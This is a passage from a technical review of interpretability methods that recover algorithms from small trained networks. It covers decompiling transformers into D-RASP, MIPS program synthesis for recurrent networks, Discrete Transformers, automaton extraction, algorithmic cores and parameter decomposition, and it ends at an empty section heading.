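1. flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)
2. reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

Positions count from zero. For the word "hey", the first line makes position 0 read position 2, position 1 read itself, and position 2 read position 0. The second line fetches the letters from those positions, which gives "yeh". If a position reads two others that hold 10 and 20, it receives their average, 15. That example comes from *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that does the reverse and turns RASP programs into transformers.

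RASP drew wider interest because it seemed to predict length generalisation (correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training). *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives short programs in a dialect of RASP for tasks such as counting, copying and finding the most frequent item. It is also a source of the conjecture that if a task has such a program, a transformer trained on short inputs will give correct answers on longer ones. The conjecture makes intuitive sense, because a program for reversing a word, for example, works at any length. But its predictions could be right even if trained networks worked in an entirely different way. To find out how they worked, researchers needed to extract a program from a network trained in the ordinary way.

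### An exact but enormous program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called decompilation. It translates a trained transformer into D-RASP, a dialect of the RASP programming language. D-RASP starts with two variables, "token" for the symbol at each position and "pos" for the position itself. It keeps RASP's select, aggregate and elementwise operations, and adds "project", which turns a variable into logits. D-RASP also scores positions and converts the scores into shares, as attention does, whereas the original RASP only marks positions as read or unread.

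The rewriting relies on the fact that a transformer adds things up. At the first layer, the activations at each position are the sum of one list of numbers for the symbol and another for the position. An attention head computes its score for two positions by multiplying these sums together:

score = (E·token + P·pos)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·pos)

Here E and P are the embedding tables for symbols and positions, and Q and K are the head's weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each becomes one select line. The line for symbol with symbol contains the table EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column for each symbol in the alphabet, so a person can look up how strongly a position holding "b" attends to one holding "a". The description no longer includes the network's 256 internal activations,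 which mean nothing individually.

One part of a transformer gets in the way. Layer normalisation rescales the activations between steps, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Since the spread changes from input to input, the sum no longer splits into terms with fixed tables. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

(x − mean) / spread × γ + β becomes (x − mean) × γ′ + β

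If this replacement were exact, the D-RASP program would provably compute the same outputs as the network. In practice the replacement is approximate, and on some networks it fails badly.

The exact program is also far too long to read. A head in the second layer can receive information directly from the input, through any head in the first layer, or through the feed-forward layer, and each route needs its own variable. With four heads per layer, and with feed-forward layers split so that each route has its own function, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer compares every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach it, which takes four million select lines. The four heads in that layer therefore account for nearly all of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

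### From sixteen million lines to three

Huang and colleagues prune this program in three stages without writing it out in full. They first prune connections between whole components, where each connection stands for many lines of the program. They then split the surviving connections into individual routes and prune those. Finally, they split what remains into the pairs of variables that attention compares, and prune again.

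At each stage, every connection has a gate. Closing the gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant, so it no longer carries information about the input. This is a causal intervention, like the ablations in earlier sections, but a training procedure adjusts all the gates at once. It is set up to keep the pruned network's predictions close to the original's, with a penalty for each open gate. A larger penalty gives a shorter and less accurate program, so the team runs the procedure with many penalties. They count decompilation as a success if at least one program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of the test inputs, and they then choose the shortest such program. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position that mattered in training.

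Besides deleting parts of the network, pruning trains the constants that replace the deleted signals, the constants in layer normalisation, and the separate functions into which it splits each feed-forward layer. It fits all of these to imitate the original network. A surviving program is therefore good evidence that a small part of the network is enough for the task, but because some pieces were fitted, the program could differ somewhat from what the network did before.

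The last step replaces tables and functions with primitives, which are ready-made operations with readable names. For select and project, the library contains seven kinds of table, including "the same symbol", "the position k places back", "every kth position" and "all positions equally". For elementwise operations, it contains functions such as one that keeps only the largest entry in a list. The program accepts a primitive if the match stays high enough. If none fits a table, the program pushes the table's numbers towards zero and towards whole numbers to make it easier to read. If none fits a function, it collects sample inputs and traces which output symbols each input promotes. A person then has to work out what the table or function does.

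For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 16-million-line program shrinks to three lines, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

1. a1 = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
2. logits = project(a1, same symbol)
3. prediction = softmax(logits)

Suppose the input is "banana", with a marker at each end. Line 1 averages over all eight positions, so a1 holds the share of each symbol: 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", 1/8 for "b", and 1/8 for each marker. Line 2 turns each letter's share into that letter's logit and ignores the markers. Line 3 converts the logits into probabilities, and "a" gets the highest. The program doesn't refer to position or length, so it works equally well on a much longer word. The exact program for a single-layer network had only 56 lines, and it shrank to the same three.

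Sorting shows what happens when the library runs out. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the network has to write 4, 9, 10, 15 and then an end marker. The program has five lines:

1. s1 = select(token, token, table A)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. b1 = elementwise(a1, function f)
4. logits = project(b1, same symbol)
5. prediction = softmax(logits)

No primitive matched table A or function f, but table A has a visible pattern. Its scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and then fall off. When the network has just written 9, it attends mostly to 10 and much less to 15, so line 2 produces a mixture dominated by 10. Function f sharpens this mixture to 10 alone, which becomes the next output. Once the network has written 15, no larger number remains, so attention spreads out over everything, and f turns this spread-out mixture into the end marker. At the beginning, a separator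 after the input serves as the current number and always attends to the smallest number.

This is close to selection sort, which repeatedly picks the smallest remaining item. The method found it without anyone proposing selection sort first. But a person had to work out that table A meant "the next number up", and the finished program agrees with the network on only 90% of inputs.

### Which networks could be decompiled

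The team trained transformers with one, two or four layers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on long inputs, and some others for comparison. At least one network generalised to long inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and decompilation succeeded on all eight. On the other three (adding binary numbers, copying a string with many repetitions, and deciding whether the number of ones is even), no network generalised and decompilation failed.

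They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The network reads a valid string and has to output, at every step, which symbols may come next. Networks generalised on 14 of the languages, and the team decompiled nine of these. Decompilation failed on the three languages where networks did not generalise. Some of the nine decompiled languages are very easy, and three of the programs contain no attention. The program for strings made only of ones is a constant, and the other two need only a table of which symbols may follow the current one.

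In a plain-language article with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) summarises the pattern: models that do not generalise to longer inputs cannot be decompiled. The paper's results are less clear-cut for networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The team trained ten such networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Generalised, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 | Different programs found |
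|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The two columns agree closely, but at least three networks were decompiled even though they didn't generalise, and at least three others generalised but couldn't be decompiled. Generalisation here means more than 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, so some of these exceptions may be networks that scored close to that threshold. The conjecture about short programs holds as a strong tendency, and these networks are the best evidence so far that the programs exist inside trained networks and not only in theory.

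The published programs are also only partly readable as code. Across them, primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of the functions in feed-forward layers. A person had to interpret the rest from plots. In two programs, inserting the primitives lowered the match below the 90% bar, from 92% to 80% for one of the interleaved-string networks and from 94% to 86% for one of the counting networks, though in both cases the team had a more accurate program for the same task from another network. *Decompiling Transformers*, an interactive website by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers browse the extracted programs and click on each line to see what it computes.

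### Expected and unexpected programs

Many of the programs confirmed what researchers already believed. Weiss and colleagues had described counting symbols with a histogram, as the three-line program does, in their original work on RASP. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols is a known mechanism called an induction head. It labels each position with the symbol before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current symbol and copies the symbol there. If the input is 14, 23, 6 and the network has just written 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and copies the 6. Researchers had seen induction heads in language models and had predicted this program for copying. The prediction might have been wrong, so recovering the program automatically is evidence for both the prediction and the method.

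Nested brackets gave a more interesting result. The task is to track how many brackets are open, up to some maximum depth. For a maximum of four, the program has only four lines. The first averages over all positions equally, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The second applies a function with three rules: another opening bracket may follow if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start marker

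a closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing ones, and the string may end if the two are equal. The start marker works as a unit of measurement. Shares shrink as a string gets longer, but there is always exactly one start marker, so its share shrinks at the same rate. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference is one start marker's worth, so one bracket is open.

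In the networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12, attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, which no one would do when writing the program by hand. The first step therefore produces lopsided counts, which later lines compensate for. The program for depth 2 has nine lines, although its task is easier than that of the four-line program for depth 4. It still gives the right answer on every test string up to length 150. Huang and colleagues call the uneven weights intriguing, but Wen and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that transformers can recognise nested brackets with unbalanced attention, and that this may eventually cause errors on very long strings.

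The networks that copied strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats are better evidence that the decompiled program comes from the weights rather than the researchers' expectations. To continue such a string, a network has to look up the last two symbols together, because either one alone may occur several times. The team decompiled one network at two points in its training. After 3,300 steps, it scored positions separately for matching the current symbol and for matching the previous one, then added the two scores so that the position matching both stood out. Later in training, its feed-forward layer combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable, with a separate entry for every possible triple, and attention matched these entries directly. Accuracy hardly changed between the two versions, but any single hypothesis about the algorithm would have been wrong for at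 least one of them.

One program remains partly unexplained. A network for the three interleaved strings counts bits at every third position, as expected, but it also counts the bits at all other positions and subtracts that count at about half the strength. Huang and colleagues suggest this might be a correction. Once the primitives are in place, the program agrees with the network on only 80% of inputs. They extracted a simpler program from a different network.

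### Code from recurrent networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) had already automated the whole process for recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), assumes that a trained network moves between a limited number of internal states, like a finite automaton. It produces ordinary Python code in four steps.

1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
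2. It simplifies the weights with transformations that leave the network's behaviour unchanged.
3. It works out which bits or whole numbers the hidden states stand for.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that describe how these values change at each step.

The third step, which is central to the method, looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, and the network is probably storing a whole number. With several dimensions, the same idea finds the grid on which the states lie, even if the grid is skewed and many of its points are missing. If the states form two, four or eight clusters instead, MIPS treats them as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program.

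In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which stand for two bits. MIPS found these rules, where c and d are the incoming digits:

next a = b XOR c XOR d

next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

The output is a, and b is the carry. This is the ripple-carry adder from textbooks on digital circuits, and also the way children learn to add on paper. The team then verified, partly by hand, that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing could not establish.

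MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the 62 from examples but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest. MIPS's success rate depends heavily on the list of tasks. Michaud and colleagues removed every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and favoured tasks built on functions such as maximum and absolute value, which they expected networks with ReLU to learn easily. Of the 32 solved tasks, seven only require repeating the current item or an earlier one, and six more require adding up the last few numbers.

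MIPS recovered a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed on the running maximum, which ARC's researchers had found by hand in their network of 432 weights. Sometimes the hidden states were so noisy that a few entries in the table of rules came out wrong. A person could still recognize the intended formula, but the automatic search could not find it. In other cases, such as finding the majority value, the network stored information in continuous quantities, so there was no grid for MIPS to find.

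### A transformer built to be read

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (January 2026) avoid messy internals by changing the network before training it. Their Discrete Transformer stores its information as a list of separate numbers and never adds one on top of another. Each attention head copies a number from a single position, and each small feed-forward unit normally reads just two numbers and produces one. At the start of training, the choices of which position to copy from and which numbers to read are soft mixtures of the options, which gradual adjustment can improve. Training then slowly lowers a setting called the temperature from 10 to 0.1, until each mixture settles on one option.

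To extract the code, a program checks whether each head always copies from a fixed number of places back or copies the largest or smallest value within some window. For each feed-forward unit, a search program tries formulas until one fits the unit's inputs and outputs. Extraction then works backwards from the answer, substituting each formula into the next.

One task is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The code that comes out at first is full of unhelpful constants such as −0.41 and 3.57, but it simplifies to

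y = x + x′ − 2xx′

where x and x′ are the current and previous bits. The formula gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. But the feed-forward unit does not multiply its two inputs by each other. It adds them with weights and passes the sums through a simple function such as ReLU. There are only four possible pairs of bits, and many formulas agree on all four. The search has recovered the function of this unit and not the steps inside it, so the extracted program describes the network's algorithm only down to the level of its units.

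Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for balanced brackets, 67% for dividing a binary number by three, and 2% for simulating a particle in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average. MIPS cannot handle these tasks. They left out tasks whose rule the formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

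Because the designers control which parts exist, they can push the network towards a different algorithm. The usual solution for finding the larger of two numbers was arithmetic: x′ + ReLU(x − x′). When the team removed all the feed-forward units, the network learned to find the larger number by attention instead. In another task, about a weight on a spring, the normal solution was

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

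With the two most recent outputs hidden, the network learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The second rule follows from the first by substituting the formula for yₜ₋₁, so a person could have derived it in one line, but the usual training did not produce it. These experiments also show the main drawback of the approach, which is that an ordinary network trained on the same task may well learn something different from what a Discrete Transformer learns.

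| | Type of network | Success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary small transformers | 17 of the 22 tasks on which a network generalised | Repeated pruning runs of up to 5,000 steps per stage, then reading unmatched tables by hand |
| Michaud and colleagues | The smallest recurrent network that learns the task | 32 of 62 tasks | Training five networks for each design tried, from about 75 million possible designs |
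| Zhang and colleagues | Transformers with a special design | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, and five continuous ones | A few minutes to several tens of minutes per extraction, after a search over designs |

The success rates are not comparable because each team chose tasks that suited its method. MIPS tries only some of the 75 million designs, moving up the list in growing jumps until one works and then searching back down for a smaller one.

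### What the language rules out

Michaud and colleagues write that their approach, MIPS, has "the potential to discover entirely new algorithms", but their results don't include one. MIPS can write a formula for any rule that turns bits into a bit, and it can fit any weighted sum of whole numbers. For other rules on whole numbers, it searches formulas of at most six symbols, using ten operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. If one of these rules needs a longer formula, or an operation not on that list, MIPS returns a program that gives wrong answers. For these rules, it can combine familiar operations in an unfamiliar way, but only in very short formulas.

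The Discrete Transformer has a similar limit, because someone has to think of an attention pattern and add it to a list before the extracted program can include it. This caused no problems in the original tasks, where heads that matched no listed pattern didn't affect the answer. But when Zhang and colleagues added a task that required looking up a value by its key, they first had to add "find the matching key" to the list. Extraction then worked almost perfectly.

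D-RASP is much more permissive, since its tables and functions can contain anything. Any transformer of the right type can be translated exactly into a D-RASP program, provided that layer normalisation doesn't prevent it. Most of the operations in the published programs matched no primitive in the library but stayed in the programs anyway, so the method can find operations that the library has no name for.

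Because of this freedom, a single line can hide an entire algorithm. One of the formal languages consists of strings with an even number of a's, and its program has five lines. The first two find the position of the start marker, and the third passes that position and the current one to a function that no primitive matched. Huang and colleagues could see from sample outputs that the function permits the string to end at every second position. It must therefore work out whether the distance between the two positions is even, but the program does not show how.

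Modular addition would probably have the same problem, though Huang and colleagues did not test it. The fixed-attention network from the Pizza experiments averages its two inputs and passes the result through one feed-forward layer, so a D-RASP program for it might need only four lines: average the tokens, apply a function, project, predict. All the circles and angles would be inside the function. Sampling its inputs and outputs would show that it adds remainders, which was already known. The library contains no waves, and D-RASP describes everything in terms of symbols and positions, which makes waves look like large tables of unrelated numbers.

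Decompilation is therefore best at finding how information moves through a network: which positions it reads, in what order, and what it combines. In the copying networks, this movement was most of the algorithm, and the method found two versions of the algorithm without anyone proposing either first. When most of the computation happens inside one function, the method locates that function but doesn't explain what it computes.

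### When a failure to decompile means something

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method works on every network. They argue that a network that fails on longer inputs has probably learned a patchwork of shortcuts, for which no short program exists. They therefore consider the failure to decompile such a network "an interesting scientific insight" and not a fault of the method. They accept that the method might sometimes miss a short program that does exist, for instance because layer normalisation matters too much, but they think this is uncommon.

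Their results on formal languages give some reason for doubt. Decompilation failed on five of the 14 languages where the networks generalised, each time because the network stopped working when layer normalisation was made linear. All five networks had been perfectly accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols. Either the method missed their short programs, or they have none and are exceptions to the conjecture that length generalisation is a sign of a short program. If every failure counted as proof that no program exists, no evidence could count against the conjecture.

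Two of the five failures look the same, and only outside knowledge suggests that they have different causes. One is on nested brackets with a maximum depth of three. Decompilation succeeded for depths of 2, 4 and 12, always with some form of counting, so the network for depth 3 quite likely counts too and the method missed it. The other is on a language in which the network has to remember what followed the most recent instruction to store a value. According to theory, a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express this language, so failure is expected here. The team suspects that the network did so well only because the test strings were not especially hard.

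The failures on algorithmic tasks are also ambiguous. The best network for binary addition got 50% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, and the best network for telling whether the number of ones is even or odd got 93.9%. Neither network had fully learned its task, so the lack of a neat program is not surprising.

In the first of two further experiments, the team took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them on short inputs only. Three of the networks could then be decompiled. They had failed originally because the programs also had to reproduce their erratic behaviour on long inputs. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero, even though the networks answered almost all the short inputs correctly.

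In the second experiment, the team kept layer normalisation and only tried to remove connections. Most of the networks that had resisted decompilation still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match. Layer normalisation was therefore not the only obstacle, and it is more plausible that these networks have no short program to find. But this is evidence only about programs written in terms of whole components, symbols and positions, and a short program might exist in other terms. For example, a network that multiplies remainders looked just as disorderly until somebody sorted the numbers by their logarithms.

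## Can structure be found before anyone has a name for it?

Program extraction requires the researcher to choose a language in advance. Other methods require fewer assumptions. They search for hidden states that function interchangeably in a network, for a few directions in the activations that carry a whole computation, or for parts of the weights that matter only on some inputs. The researcher interprets the results afterward but still has to decide in advance what kind of structure to look for.

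### Histories that lead to the same state

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. Each input symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its output depends only on its current state. Streaming parity, the task of reporting whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones, needs two states, "even" and "odd". A one switches the state and a zero leaves it unchanged. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the automaton starts at even, moves to odd, stays there, returns to even and finishes at odd.

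In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how a network arrives at such an algorithm. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU neurons on every sequence of up to ten bits. The network then gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 bits, whereas none of the transformers in the decompilation experiments generalised on parity. Van Rossem and Saxe turned the network into an automaton in three steps.

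1. They ran the network on every training sequence and recorded its hidden state after each one.
2. They counted two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below a small cut-off, 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.
3. For each remaining state, they recorded the network's output and which state came next after a 0 and after a 1.

The second step is safe because a recurrent network's future outputs depend only on its hidden state and the inputs still to come. If two input histories lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will produce the same outputs for any inputs that follow.

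The researchers repeated the extraction throughout training, which let them watch the algorithm form. The early automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training sequence, which amounts to memorising the answers. Once the training error was close to zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. From that point, the network gave correct outputs at every length they tested. 103,460 pairs of histories merged, and in every pair both histories required the same later outputs, whereas about half of randomly chosen pairs would have required different ones.

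Nothing in the training procedure asks for mergers, but they can be the quickest way to reduce the error. Suppose that two histories should have the same output and the network gets only one of them right. Moving the other hidden state towards the correct one fixes the mistake. Van Rossem and Saxe describe this with an idealised model in which training can move two nearby hidden states freely. In the model, the squared distance between them ends up as

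A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero only if the two histories call for the same output after every continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations. If A is −4 and B is 0, the result is −2 + 2 = 0 and the states merge. If A is still −4 but B is 3, the result is about 1.6 and they stay apart. According to the model, states merge only with enough training data and small enough starting weights. In the experiments, accuracy on 100-bit sequences did jump from chance to 100% as the researchers increased the data or reduced the starting weights.

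The model also implies that short histories often fail to merge, so the trained network had far more than two states. The researchers reduced them to two with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure that merges states that no future input could distinguish. This reduction depends only on the network's outputs, and any finite automaton that computes parity reduces to the same two states. The mergers inside the network are therefore better evidence of how it works. A network that counted the ones and then checked whether the count was even would need a new hidden state for every count, so its automaton would never become finite.

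Parity has a name, but the procedure doesn't use it. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on automata that a program had generated at random, with between one and seven states. The program started with one state and gave each transition a 75% chance of leading to a new state, until there were seven. The networks developed in much the same way as on parity, and in the example that the researchers published, the learned automaton was equal to the one that defined the task. A small automaton of this kind might look like this (the example is invented):

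| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

From state 1, the sequence 0, 1, 1 leads to states 2, 3 and 2, so the output is 1. No ordinary word describes the sequences that produce an output of 1, but the table describes them completely, and a person can use it to predict the output for a sequence of any length. The researchers had each random automaton before training, so these are not discoveries of unfamiliar algorithms, but they do show that the extraction works just as well when there is no familiar concept to recognise.

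Names become necessary when automata get large. A recurrent network that kept a running total modulo 113 would have at least 113 states, and its table would be hard to use until somebody noticed that the states formed a ring. The method also assumes that a network's memory consists of separate states, which suits some networks better than others. In a transformer trained to subtract modulo 96, the researchers found no clear mergers in the hidden activations but found a similar pattern in the attention. That result depended on the cut-off. With a much larger or smaller one, they would have counted either a single state or one for each input.

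### A small core inside a larger network

Continuous quantities need a different approach. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) uses a method called Algorithmic Core Extraction to find directions (weighted combinations of activations) in each network separately, then compares them across networks trained from different random starts. The weights of such networks usually differ a great deal, so anything the networks share is more likely to be necessary for the task than an accident of one training run.

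1. Extract: record the activations at one layer for many inputs, and calculate how much the outputs would respond to a small change in each activation. Find the directions that both vary from input to input and affect the output.
2. Validate: keep only these directions and check that accuracy holds up, then remove only these directions and check that accuracy falls to about chance.
3. Identify: fit a matrix that describes how the network's position along these directions changes from one step to the next, and calculate the matrix's eigenvalues.

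In the first step, H is a table of the activations, with their averages subtracted, and J is a table of the responses. A standard factorisation of HJᵀ ranks directions by both how much they vary and how much they affect the output, so a direction that lacks either property ranks low. The directions that pass both ablation tests form the core. Eigenvalues are useful for the third step because they describe how a matrix stretches, shrinks or rotates things, and they stay the same in any basis. Two networks can therefore have matching eigenvalues even if their activations look nothing alike.

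Schiffman first tried the method on a Markov chain with four symbols arranged in a ring. At each step, the current symbol repeats with a probability of 75%, and otherwise the next symbol in the ring follows. No predictor can be right more than 75% of the time. Three small transformers, each with 64 activations at the layer analyzed, all reached 74.8%. In each, the method found a core of three directions. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% when only the core was kept and fell to 24–26% when it was removed, where chance is 25%.

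The three cores were almost at right angles to one another, as randomly chosen directions would be. But after the best change of basis, their activations were strongly correlated, at 0.999 for the first two directions and at least 0.927 for the third. The first two correlations mean little, since random sets of three directions also scored 0.89 and 0.65 in a larger experiment with 12 networks. The third direction did distinguish the cores from the random sets, at 0.95 against 0.16. The cores' eigenvalues were also close to those of the chain itself. The chain's are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5 (besides a 1 that every such chain has), and the cores matched the first two to two decimal places and had 0.48 to 0.51 for the third.

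Schiffman concludes that the cores encode the dynamics of the chain, but the results would fit equally well if the cores only recorded the current symbol. The best prediction depends only on that symbol, and three directions are enough to tell four symbols apart. The matrix that best predicted such a core's next position would still have the chain's eigenvalues, because they come from the sequence. The experiment shows that the method can discard 61 of 64 directions without any description of the task's structure. However, it isn't a hard test, because principal component analysis, a standard technique based only on how much activations vary, found the same core.

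In a more demanding test, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. They grokked after about 800 passes through the training data, and a necessary and sufficient core appeared at the same time. To identify what the core did, Schiffman averaged its activations for each of the 53 answers and fitted a matrix that mapped each average to the next answer's average (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on). Before grokking, the matrix's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle, so it shrank vectors as it rotated them. At grokking, the eigenvalues moved onto the circle, as they would for pure rotations. The three networks used different sets of rotations.

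A general procedure recovered the circles of the wave method without a Fourier transform. But it relied on one piece of human knowledge, the decision to step from each answer to the answer plus one, which is a natural choice for addition. In a network that multiplies, the same step would probably not have produced clean rotations, because the circles there follow the order of the discrete logarithms. The researcher would have had to think of multiplying by a generator instead.

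### When the core keeps growing

Schiffman then kept training the networks for 20,000 passes and found that their cores grew from about 15 directions to about 50. The number of directions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed before the network failed rose steeply. By 2,000 passes, about ten directions were enough to preserve accuracy, but about 18 had to be removed to reduce it to chance. The cores stayed compact in copies of the networks that continued training without weight decay from pass 900.

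Weight decay makes the network use more directions because it penalizes the squares of the weights. Suppose the right answer needs a lead of 1, and every rotation contributes to the lead in proportion to its strength. A single rotation of strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1. Two rotations of strength 0.5 give the same lead with a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and 26 equal rotations give it with a penalty of about 0.04. Once the network has learned the task, weight decay therefore spreads the computation over all the available rotations, of which there are 26 for modulus 53.

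This may explain why transformers had seemed to use only a handful of frequencies when, under the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, they should use all of them. Schiffman's transformers used only a handful until they were trained for longer. Other designs may not behave this way, and part of the evidence is weaker than it appears, because once the averages for 53 answers spread out over 52 directions, a matrix that steps through them has all 26 rotations whatever the network does. The ablations are better evidence for redundancy because they don't depend on that matrix.

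Redundancy makes it harder to work out a network's algorithm from its core. Fifty necessary directions could implement one complicated procedure or many copies of a simple one, and the ablation tests do not show which. Schiffman suggests studying networks soon after they grok, or reducing weight decay at that point to keep the core small.

Work on large language models starts with a human concept. Schiffman chose subject-verb agreement, a familiar grammatical rule, scored six models on how strongly they favored "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", and found a single direction in each that controls the choice. In one example, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman accepts that extracting a core from a network with many functions first requires a precise question.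 A network trained on a single exact task avoids this problem because the task defines the question.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Automata and cores both describe activations. Parameter decomposition applies to the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose writing all of a network's weights as a sum of parts that meet three conditions:

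- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The simplest kind of part is a matrix of rank one, which computes a single weighted combination of its inputs and outputs the result in a single direction. The three conditions conflict with each other. For example, treating the whole network as one part would satisfy the first two, but that part would not be simple. All three are based on the idea that the best account of a network is the shortest one, and none of them refers to waves, cosets or any other concept from the task.

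To test this, researchers need networks whose true parts they already know. One such network takes five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to restore the original five:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one column for each input. In the trained network, the columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Most inputs are usually zero, and when only one input is on, only its column matters. The five columns are therefore good candidates for the true parts. Ordinary matrix factorisation could not find them, because it splits a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

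Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method Braun and colleagues developed, uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for a given input. It keeps a fixed number of the most important parts, runs the network with only those parts, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. On the pentagon network, the parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. The researcher had to choose the number of active parts in advance, and a poor choice spoiled the result. In networks with more complicated tasks, some parts mixed the computations for two inputs. Each part had as many parameters as the whole network, so the method would have taken a great deal of computing power on a large one.

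Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with random ablations. Every part now has rank one and belongs to a single weight matrix. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, and a part with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the parts and the importances so that the output stays the same despite this interference, with a penalty on high importances.

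The random amounts catch errors that a single ablation would miss. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Removing only one changes the output, and since the random amounts will often shrink one part more than the other, the method has to mark both as important.

The table shows how well each method recovered the true columns in the pentagon network and in a larger one that compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers. A perfect score is 1.

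| | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, 5 inputs into 2 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Length, 5 inputs into 2 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| Direction, 40 inputs into 10 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Length, 40 inputs into 10 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

The two methods disagreed on another test network, which uses 50 neurons to approximate x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs and so has to share neurons between computations. Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each input. The attribution-based method also found about 100 parts in the weights leading out, but the stochastic method found 50 that were active together on almost every input, so they are in effect one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think that the stochastic method's answer is right and that the attribution-based method's answer resulted from a bad setting, but they also say they were originally unsure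 which to expect, so deciding what the network's true parts were was partly a matter of judgement.

The stochastic method is also sensitive to one setting, the penalty on importance. When the researchers made this penalty too large, this method too split the outgoing weights into roughly one part per input. They could tell something was wrong because the importances of parts that should have been essential fell well below 1 and the output no longer matched. In networks with two or three layers, the results also varied with the random start. Every part has rank one, so somebody has to decide which parts belong together. The researchers did this by eye, using what they knew about the toy networks.

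A more basic limitation is that parameter decomposition assumes a network uses different parts on different inputs, which is a poor fit for the kind of network this report has mostly dealt with. The transformer that added modulo 113 used all five key frequencies for every sum, so the method would have little basis for separating them. The same problem appeared on a smaller scale when the researchers inserted a layer that copies two numbers. The stochastic method correctly found two parts, but any two perpendicular directions would have served equally well, because both parts are always needed.

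### From toy networks to a small language model

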